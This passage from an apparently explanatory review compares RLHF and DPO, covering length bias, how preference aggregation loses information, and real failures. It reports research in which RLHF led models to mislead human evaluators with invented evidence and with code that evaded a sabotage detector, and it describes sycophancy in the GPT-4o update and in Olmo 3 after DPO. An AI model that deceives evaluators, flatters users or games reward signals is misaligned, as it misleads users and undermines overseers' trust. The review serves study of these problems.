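In another test, the team replaced the reward model with a rule that gave higher scores to answers closer to a target length. PPO with this rule beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% with the real reward models. Language models judged these comparisons, and such judges often favour longer answers. Length alone didn't determine their judgements, though. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training with the length rule did, but won only 48% of comparisons. The team suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy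 had to add detail to reach the target.

The bias towards longer answers was much weaker in the preference data than in the trained reward models. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score, among answers to the same prompt, was between 0.55 and 0.72. The team found that the reward models had learned little from most pairs and relied heavily on a minority of easy ones in which the longer answer won.

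No remedy worked on every task. Larger KL penalties, penalties on length and rescaled rewards generally shortened the answers, but they also lowered the reward, and the answers were still longer than the starting model's. The best result came from balancing the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. The resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. The same balancing made the policy worse on RLCD, and on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance.

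RLHF doesn't always make answers longer. A short refusal is often the least harmful answer, and in one experiment, a reward model trained only on harmlessness gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers. PPO with that reward model did not increase length.

### Length in DPO, and what is left after correcting for it

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of amplification in DPO. Preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the Anthropic dialogues, and 38 and 35 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

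On new answers that the trained policy wrote, DPO's implicit reward tended to rise with length, which explained 30% to 46% of its variation. On the dataset's own answers, the reward had little or no correlation with length, so a developer who checked for length bias using the original pairs would have missed it.

Park's team corrected for length by subtracting a penalty of α per token from the reward in RLHF's objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty gives

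$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the preferred answer is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. With α at 0.01 and a preferred answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.62.

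The correction made answers much shorter and barely changed overall win rates, which rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries. When answers were about the same length, policies with the correction and a small β beat ordinary DPO policies with a large β by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. So DPO can improve answers in ways other than making them longer. Park's team didn't calculate what share of DPO's gains came from length, so we can't compare their results directly with the shares Singhal and colleagues found for PPO.

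Length also helps to explain why DPO often seems to finish learning early. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked there, while answer length and KL divergence kept growing. With the correction, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers, so ordinary DPO's early peak may partly reflect how quickly its answers lengthened.

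The loss itself may be another cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is sensitive to length because of how it calculates an answer's probability, and proposes a version that reduces the influence of extra tokens. Models trained with this version wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter than models trained with existing methods, and did better on the paper's tests, especially in reasoning.

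Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added Park's correction to their own experiments, win rates still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference policy. They suggest that a model learns simple features first when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference policy.

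## Evidence about the people: what pairwise comparisons fail to record

RLHF and DPO learn what people want only from the choices people made. If labellers favour a wrong answer, or the record of a choice omits something important, both methods train on flawed data, though the flaw can affect them differently.

### What agreement rates reveal

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the people who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's agreed 65% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, these rates would correspond to splits of about 84–16 and 77–23 between the two answers in a pair.

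An 84–16 split could mean that every labeller is slightly unsure and would pick the same answer 84% of the time if asked repeatedly. It could also mean that 84% of labellers firmly prefer one answer and the rest firmly prefer the other. If each labeller judges the pair only once, the labels look the same in both cases. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone is unsure in the same way.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but doesn't appear in the training data. A labeller's identity is hidden context, because developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. The standard a labeller applied is also hidden context if some people judged helpfulness and others judged safety.

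High agreement wouldn't make the labels right either, since people can share the same weaknesses.

### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long-winded or sycophantic. A sycophantic answer tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their stated opinion. The evidence on sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who also found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. But when Sharma's team tested whether a model could mislead people, they explicitly prompted it to deceive. Wen's team wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would make answers misleading without that instruction.

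The researchers used PPO to train Llama 2 7B to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons and another on people's ratings of answers with arguments. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model and rewarded it when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

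Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
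|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. With the second reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

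After RLHF, the arguments more often contained cherry-picked evidence, invented evidence, or subtle errors about cause and effect. The programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. A detector that had spotted deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly did no better than chance on these models' errors.

Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in the three minutes allowed, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. A user with more time would catch more errors. But more careful labelling may not solve the problem. The people who rated the arguments for the second reward model had no time limit, and the policy trained on their ratings still became more misleading.

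Only the first row of the table tests RLHF as defined here, with a reward model fitted to pairwise choices. Wen's team did not train any models with DPO. Training with DPO on the same labels would also favour convincing arguments. But RLHF and online DPO also train on new arguments that the policy generates, so the policy can learn persuasive tricks that no labeller saw. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect from ordinary DPO, but confirming it would require a matching experiment.

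### Faulty labels and missing ones in DPO

In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO after deliberately marking the more harmful of two answers as the preferred one in 5%, 10% or 15% of the data. A separate reward model scored the harmfulness of the trained models' answers at 3.51, 3.64 and 3.67 respectively. The rise is small, and the results include no run with clean labels, so they don't show how much the first 5% of bad labels affected harmfulness.

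To correct for a bias, the team first trains the model to display it whenever the prompt contains a special trigger. The main training run then uses the triggered behaviour to identify what to discount. This cut the harmfulness scores to 2.54, 2.72 and 2.94. But the developer needs sample data for every bias, so the method can't correct a bias nobody has noticed. In a test where 30% of the labels favoured longer answers, the method had a win rate of 49%, compared with 36% for DPO. rDPO, an existing version of DPO for noisy labels, reached 57%, with longer answers.

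Comparisons also can't correct a fault that they never test. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied what models associate with African American English. They gave a model tweets in this dialect and the same tweets in standard American English, then compared the probabilities it gave to words describing the speaker's personality or job. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, ORPO (which also trains directly on pairs) and RLOO (a reinforcement learning algorithm). None of the three changed the pattern of associations much, though associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more.

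Further DPO runs with more passes over the data, other preference datasets, and comparisons translated into African American English didn't remove the pattern either. The RLOO run used a ready-made reward model, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Its main lesson is that labellers who compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness will rarely make a choice that depends on what the model associates with a dialect.

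### Two groups and three answers

Even if everyone judges carefully, pooling their choices can lose information. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and 60% of people rank them x, y, z from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them y, z, x. If each person always follows their own ranking, the answers win at these rates:

| Answer | Against x | Against y | Against z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
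| x | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most people like x best, so x beats each of the others in a direct comparison. But if people compare all the pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives y the highest score.

The reason lies in where the loss reaches its minimum. If $s_i$ is the fitted score of answer $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the rate at which it really beats answer $j$, the best fit satisfies

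$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)\;=\;\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

for every answer. The left side is the answer's predicted total of wins and the right side is its actual total. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual totals. Setting z's score to 0 gives x a score of 1.24 and y a score of 1.55. The fit therefore predicts that people choose y over x 58% of the time, when in fact they do so 40% of the time.

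Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. If people compare randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. RLHF and DPO both inherit this ranking. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, both methods produce a model that gives y more than 95% of the time.

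The ranking depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare x with y more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, x gets the highest score instead, even though their preferences are the same. No single set of scores can match all three win rates, so the most common pairs have the most influence on the scores. Common pairs also have the most influence when a policy is too limited to fit every choice. Real datasets have unequal counts. Chatbot Arena, for example, shows people new and highly ranked models more often than others.

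### How strongly people prefer an answer

It might seem obvious that x should win, but that depends on how much each group cares. Here are two sets of values that lead to exactly the same choices:

| | Value of x, y, z to the 60% | Value of x, y, z to the 40% | Average value of x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60, 0.94, 0.20 |
| Strong majority | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.14, 0.04 |

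In the first row, y is almost as good as x for the majority and far better for the minority, so y has the higher average. In the second, the majority gets little from y, and x's average is more than four times y's. The comparisons can't distinguish these cases because they record only which answer won, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many it has.

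They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. For the poorer minority, the grant may decide whether they can afford to go. Training on everyone's choices would make the chatbot mention the grant less. The Borda count tends to give extreme likes and dislikes less weight than an average would. This would be unfair in the grant example, but it can protect people from a minority with extreme demands.

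If the differences between people follow the same pattern for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by average value. The problem arises with answers like the grant advice, which matter much more to some people than to others.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to prefer z to y, y's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and their favourite, x, would win. It would be enough for just over a third of them to do this. A contractor labelling thousands of unrelated prompts has little reason to try it, but an organised group on a public comparison site might.

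### How far short of the best policy?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much satisfaction people can lose under these methods. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of average satisfaction under the best possible policy to average satisfaction under the policy the method finds. A distortion of 2 means that people might get, on average, only half the satisfaction they could have had.

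The analysis gives each person their own value between 0 and 1 for every answer, and their own Bradley–Terry model. The chance of a person choosing one answer over another is $\sigma(k\,d)$, where $d$ is the difference in value to that person and $k$ sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

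At $k = 4.6$, people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, and this limit is 2.34.

Suppose 18.7% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At $k = 4.6$, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so comparisons between any two answers split 50–50. The first answer has an average value of 0.187 and the others have 0.081, but the data don't distinguish it from them. If each person made several comparisons and the dataset recorded who made them, a method could detect that some people choose this answer almost every time.

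With no restriction on how far the policy can move, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is always above this limit and at most its square, which is 5.5 at $k = 4.6$. When the KL divergence is capped, their distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. The example that proves this has three answers, and nearly all comparisons involve one that the reference policy almost never gives. The scores of the other two then depend mostly on how often they beat this third answer, rather than on how they compare with each other. The policy can't move far enough to give the third answer often, so it mostly gives the other two, and their scores rank the worse one higher.

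That example needs comparisons that look very different from the reference policy's answers. The paper leaves open how large the distortion can get when the reference policy generates the compared answers. If people see some combinations of answers much more often than others, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids these larger losses. It looks, without scoring individual answers, for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy within the same KL limit. This policy is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. At $k = 4.6$, the method's distortion never exceeds the minimum of 2.34, however often people compare each pair, as long as every pair appears in the data and there are enough comparisons.

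In the example with x, y and z, Nash learning with no KL limit always gives x. This is the right choice for the strong majority in the table above but the wrong one for the mild majority. RLHF and DPO happen to do better in the mild case, even though Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A population sometimes has no favourite answer, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two-thirds of people then prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a circle.

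All three answers win equally often overall, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. RLHF and DPO then leave the reference policy unchanged. If that policy gives x, y and z with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that always gives z would win 53% of comparisons against it. Without a KL limit, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time, and no other policy can win more than half of its comparisons against that one.

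One person's preferences can also be circular, as when they prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this to people judging different comparisons by different qualities, such as picking the clearer of two answers but the more detailed of another two. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, cite studies of circular preferences from 1954 to 1970. Those studies establish that people can have such preferences, but not how common they are in comparisons of language models' answers.

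### Hidden groups

If different groups of labellers want different things, a developer might try to find the groups in the data and train on each one separately. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify hidden types of labeller, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

Suppose half of people rank three answers x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common, or if nobody cares and everyone chooses at random. But if people rank all three answers, y comes second every time in the divided population and only a third of the time in the others. The InstructGPT team collected rankings like these but lost the extra information by splitting them into pairs.

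Several methods, including one based on DPO, try to sort labellers into clusters and then do as well as possible for the worst-off cluster. These methods need more than one comparison from each labeller, or some other information about who made each choice.

### Can a better method repair the data?

RLHF and DPO share these faults, which lie in the comparisons and in the Bradley–Terry assumption, so switching from one method to the other won't fix them. But the comparisons account for only part of the loss. At $k = 4.6$, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below 2.34. Anything RLHF and DPO lose beyond that comes from fitting a single score to people who disagree, and Nash learning avoids this further loss with the same comparisons.

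Ye and colleagues use a second, more flexible model of people's preferences to reduce the random variation in training, and their technique works with either RLHF or DPO. On the Anthropic dialogues, its answers beat those of existing methods 77% to 81% of the time. But they show theoretically that the technique leaves the error from a wrong preference model unchanged. With unlimited data, it would still rank y above x in the earlier example.

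Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to measure the disagreement. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and training minimises

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2+s_l^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected answers. A large $s$ suggests that people disagree about an answer.

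They tested this on the Anthropic dialogues, where some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last column shows how often each model agreed with people about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

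| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table is a second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The cautious score is the bottom 1% of an answer's range, so an answer with some strongly negative labels scores badly even if its other labels are positive. Using this score halved the ordinary model's jailbreak rate but lowered accuracy by two points. The model detected where the two standards conflicted, although it was not given the standard each labeller had used.

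The team tested only reward models, so we don't know how a policy trained on the cautious score would behave. The score also gives a small minority something close to a veto, which is more appropriate for dangerous requests than for differences of taste. It suits RLHF better than DPO because a developer using RLHF can change how the reward model's output becomes a score and then train the policy again, while DPO's implicit reward is a single number with no record of disagreement.

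Another option is a policy that can treat known groups differently, even if the groups overlap. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to such policies in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In the first example, the policy could give x to the 60% and y to the 40%, so everyone would get their favourite. They prove that each group's distortion approaches the same minimum that Nash learning achieves for the whole population, and that it approaches 1, meaning no loss, if nearly everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows it. One comparison per person is enough, but a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users needs roughly 100 times as many respondents overall as a guarantee for the whole population.

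A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing between four coffees is much simpler than choosing between all the answers a language model can write. The method also requires the developer to know the relevant groups in advance and recognise their members. It takes each group's choices at face value, so a group that tends to choose flattering answers, or convincing but wrong ones, will get more of them.

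## Deployed systems: which method developers use and what has failed

Developers of released models usually combine several kinds of training rather than choosing between RLHF and DPO. Some now get their preference pairs from language models instead of people.

InstructGPT, from 2022, is the clearest case of RLHF in a released system. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3. On tasks that call for using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These gains come from supervised fine-tuning as well as PPO. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

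DPO began to spread with Zephyr-β in October 2023. Lambert lists Tülu 2, Tülu 3, Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models that later used DPO or a variant. He thinks that reinforcement learning produces slightly better models, and that developers kept using DPO because it is simple and lets them test new data quickly. If he is right, DPO's popularity is weak evidence of the quality of its results.

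### What Llama 3's reward model did

Llama 3 is harder to classify because Meta trained it with DPO but also trained a reward model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, contrasts Llama 3's use of DPO with other model families' use of RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the reward model as part of the backbone of Meta's method.

Meta went through six rounds of training after pretraining. In each round:

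1. Annotators talked to the models and compared two answers at each turn, usually from two different models. They rated how strongly they preferred one, and could edit it to make it better still.
2. Meta fitted a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
3. A recent version of Llama wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta trained the language model to imitate these answers, along with other data.
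4. Meta then trained the resulting model with DPO, mainly on the newest human comparisons.

The developers used the reward model to select answers for the policy to imitate and to help filter out poor training data, but they did not use reinforcement learning to train the policy against the reward model's scores. For the preference stage, they used DPO on pairs that people had labelled.

This also limited how much optimising against the reward model could change the policy in one round. Picking the best of $N$ answers gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 2.4 for 30 answers, whereas PPO has no such limit.

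Several details of Meta's recipe guard against problems researchers have found in DPO. The newest comparisons came from models close to the one in training, which Tang's experiments suggest is important. Meta discarded pairs where the annotator only slightly preferred one answer, and pairs with similar answers, the kind that caused trouble in Razin's refusal experiment. It also added an imitation term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2. Adding such a term was one of the remedies that worked in Razin's experiment.

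Meta also left special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a message, out of the DPO loss, which made training more stable. Some of its models had been repeating themselves at the end of an answer or stopping abruptly. Meta suspects this happened because both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO was raising and lowering their probability at once.

Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of how precisely a model follows instructions. But Meta gives no scores or PPO settings for this comparison, and Xu's experiments showed that PPO's results depend heavily on its settings. A member of the Llama 3 team, quoted by the newsletter Interconnects, said another reason for using DPO was that its simple procedure let people working on code or maths each add their own data without waiting for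 one another.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the opposite choice for Llama 3.3 70B, a later member of the same family. The researchers fitted reward models to new human comparisons and trained the policy against them with RLOO, which they chose because it had beaten both PPO and DPO in earlier tests with similar data. The Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model for English, but only to 69.8 with a multilingual one. These gains show that Meta's released model had room to improve, but the new comparisons may account for much of the difference. A fair test of RLOO against DPO would need a DPO run on the same data.

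### Preference pairs that no person labelled

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions, so outside researchers can see exactly where the preference pairs came from. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the pairs used for Olmo 2, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes those used for Tülu 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct.

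| Model | Number of pairs | Source of the answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No total given | Recent Meta models | Mainly human annotators |
| Tülu 3 | No total given | A pool of models, including the one in training | A GPT model |
| Olmo 2 | 378,341 | A pool of 20 models | GPT-4o's scores |
| Olmo 3, first part | 125,000 | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | The larger model always wins |
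| Olmo 3, second part | 125,000 | A pool of 23 open models | GPT-4.1 |

For Olmo 2, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. Olmo 3's data also included 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

The first part of Olmo 3's data relies on delta learning, the idea that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is very good. Each pair has one answer from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B is about 50 times the size, so the developers assumed that its answers would be better and labelled them all as preferred, without using a judge.

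People still wrote the judges' instructions and chose the models, but human preferences enter these pairs only indirectly, through what the judges and answering models had already learned from people. Using models as judges removes the disagreements among labellers that complicate human data and introduces the judges' own biases.

The Olmo 3 developers used DPO for more than matching preferences. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. The developers report that each stage improved Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They say DPO improved its reasoning beyond what imitation could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, they adjusted the lengths of the answers in the preference pairs to teach it to be concise.

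### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The last stage of training for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a test scores each answer, as in Xu's programming experiments.

This kind of training has been very successful, but it doesn't use a learned reward, so its success isn't evidence that RLHF is better than DPO. It doesn't show whether PPO with a reward model would make a policy's responses more tactful than DPO would.

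Ettinger and colleagues also extended Olmo 3's reinforcement learning to general chat, including some prompts whose answers a program can't verify. Lambert expects investment in reinforcement learning for reasoning to bring more developers back to using it for preferences. That investment would make RLHF easier to run well, but it wouldn't make the reward model more accurate.

### What OpenAI discloses

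OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) outlines how the company trains its models. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or by existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, which reflect questions such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

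The outline omits the full list of signals and their weights, which signals come from reward models fitted to human comparisons, how many comparisons people made, and whether a KL penalty restrains the policy. ChatGPT's training at that time clearly involved reinforcement learning and human feedback, but an outsider can't work out how much of it was RLHF in the sense used here.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

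OpenAI wrote that outline to explain what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift worse. Memory also made it worse in some cases.

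Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An example with invented numbers, since OpenAI has published no weights, shows how testing changes one at a time can miss a problem. Suppose a prompt has a candid answer and a flattering one, which the reference policy gives equally often, and β is 0.1. If the combined reward for the candid answer is 0.3 higher, RLHF's best policy gives the flattering answer 5% of the time. A change that reduces this difference by 0.2 raises the rate to 27%. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer's reward 0.1 ahead and raises the rate to 73%.

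The thumbs data also differ from the comparisons that InstructGPT's labellers made. A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another. It also comes from the person whose idea or decision the model has just praised, while a contractor usually judges answers to somebody else's question. OpenAI admitted in its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

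Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but sycophancy was not a specific complaint. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the test results were good.

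The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. Gao's team avoided this problem in their experiments by scoring policies with a separate gold model. OpenAI's closest equivalent to an independent check was its expert testers.

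By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good.

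### What the update can show about each method

The GPT-4o case, in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, shows that reinforcement learning can make a model worse while the measures its developer relies on improve. It is consistent with the experiments in which labellers approved of flattering or convincing answers.

It is less clear that this was over-optimisation in Gao's sense, where a policy is optimised too far against a fixed reward. OpenAI changed the reward, so the new policy may have optimised a worse objective well. Telling these apart would require scores and KL divergences from several points in the training run, and OpenAI has released neither. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a run that removes only the thumbs signal.

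The case can't show that DPO would have been safer, because nobody trained a second GPT-4o with DPO on the same feedback. As with the persuasive arguments in Wen's study, a model trained with DPO could have learned the same fault from pairs based on the same ratings, though with fewer chances to find new kinds of flattery. It would also have had no separate primary signal to limit the flattery, unless the developers had built one into the pairs.

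### Sycophancy after DPO in Olmo 3

In one documented case, DPO made a released model more sycophantic without any flattering answers in the data. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly. They then challenged each right answer in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

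Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded correct answers.

A person checking the pairs would have concluded that they discouraged sycophancy. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. Only 11 pairs contain a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers do what the user reasonably asked.

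The difference came from the models that wrote the answers. Larger models often give in more easily, and Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers in the delta learning pairs, did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. If one model writes every preferred answer and another every rejected answer, DPO in effect learns to tell the two models apart. Let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that they give to an answer. The reward that best predicts the labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$, and putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

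$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the two models differ only in that the first uses bullet points in 20% of its answers and the second in 10%. If the reference policy also uses them in 10% of its answers, the best policy uses them in 20% at β = 1 and 99.7% at β = 0.1. This happens even if nobody prefers bullet points. The formula can't fully explain the sycophancy, because users hardly ever push back in the pairs. Olmo must also have generalised from other differences between the two models' answers.

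To test the explanation, the team swapped the labels on the delta learning pairs, so that the smaller model's answer was always marked as preferred. The trained model then gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels. The team also trained models on pairs from 15 combinations of answering models. The log of the ratio between the two answering models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results.

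DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. In the official versions of Tülu 3, sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage, but it more than doubled when the team replaced Tülu's pairs with new ones from the two Qwen models. Six other losses that contrast preferred and rejected answers, including IPO, raised Olmo's sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Training only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase. The team did not test RLHF. In theory, a reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn the same difference between the two Qwen models, and RLHF would then train the policy to reproduce it.

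Removing 60,000 harmful pairs also left Olmo 3's sycophancy almost unchanged, because the effect was spread across the whole dataset. The team used a method from Xiao and Aranguri, who had found several unwanted changes in Olmo 2 after DPO, including longer answers and a tendency to comply with harmful requests when something else in the prompt acted as a distraction. In Olmo 2, filtering out 30,000 pairs had removed 63% of that harmful compliance.

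These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and cover one narrow kind of sycophancy. GPT-4o's problem was mostly flattery and emotional validation, and OpenAI's two accounts include no comparable measurement of it, so the cases can't show which method causes more sycophancy. Blank and colleagues recommend that developers who use DPO take the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, which is easier with a large pool of models than with a single pair.
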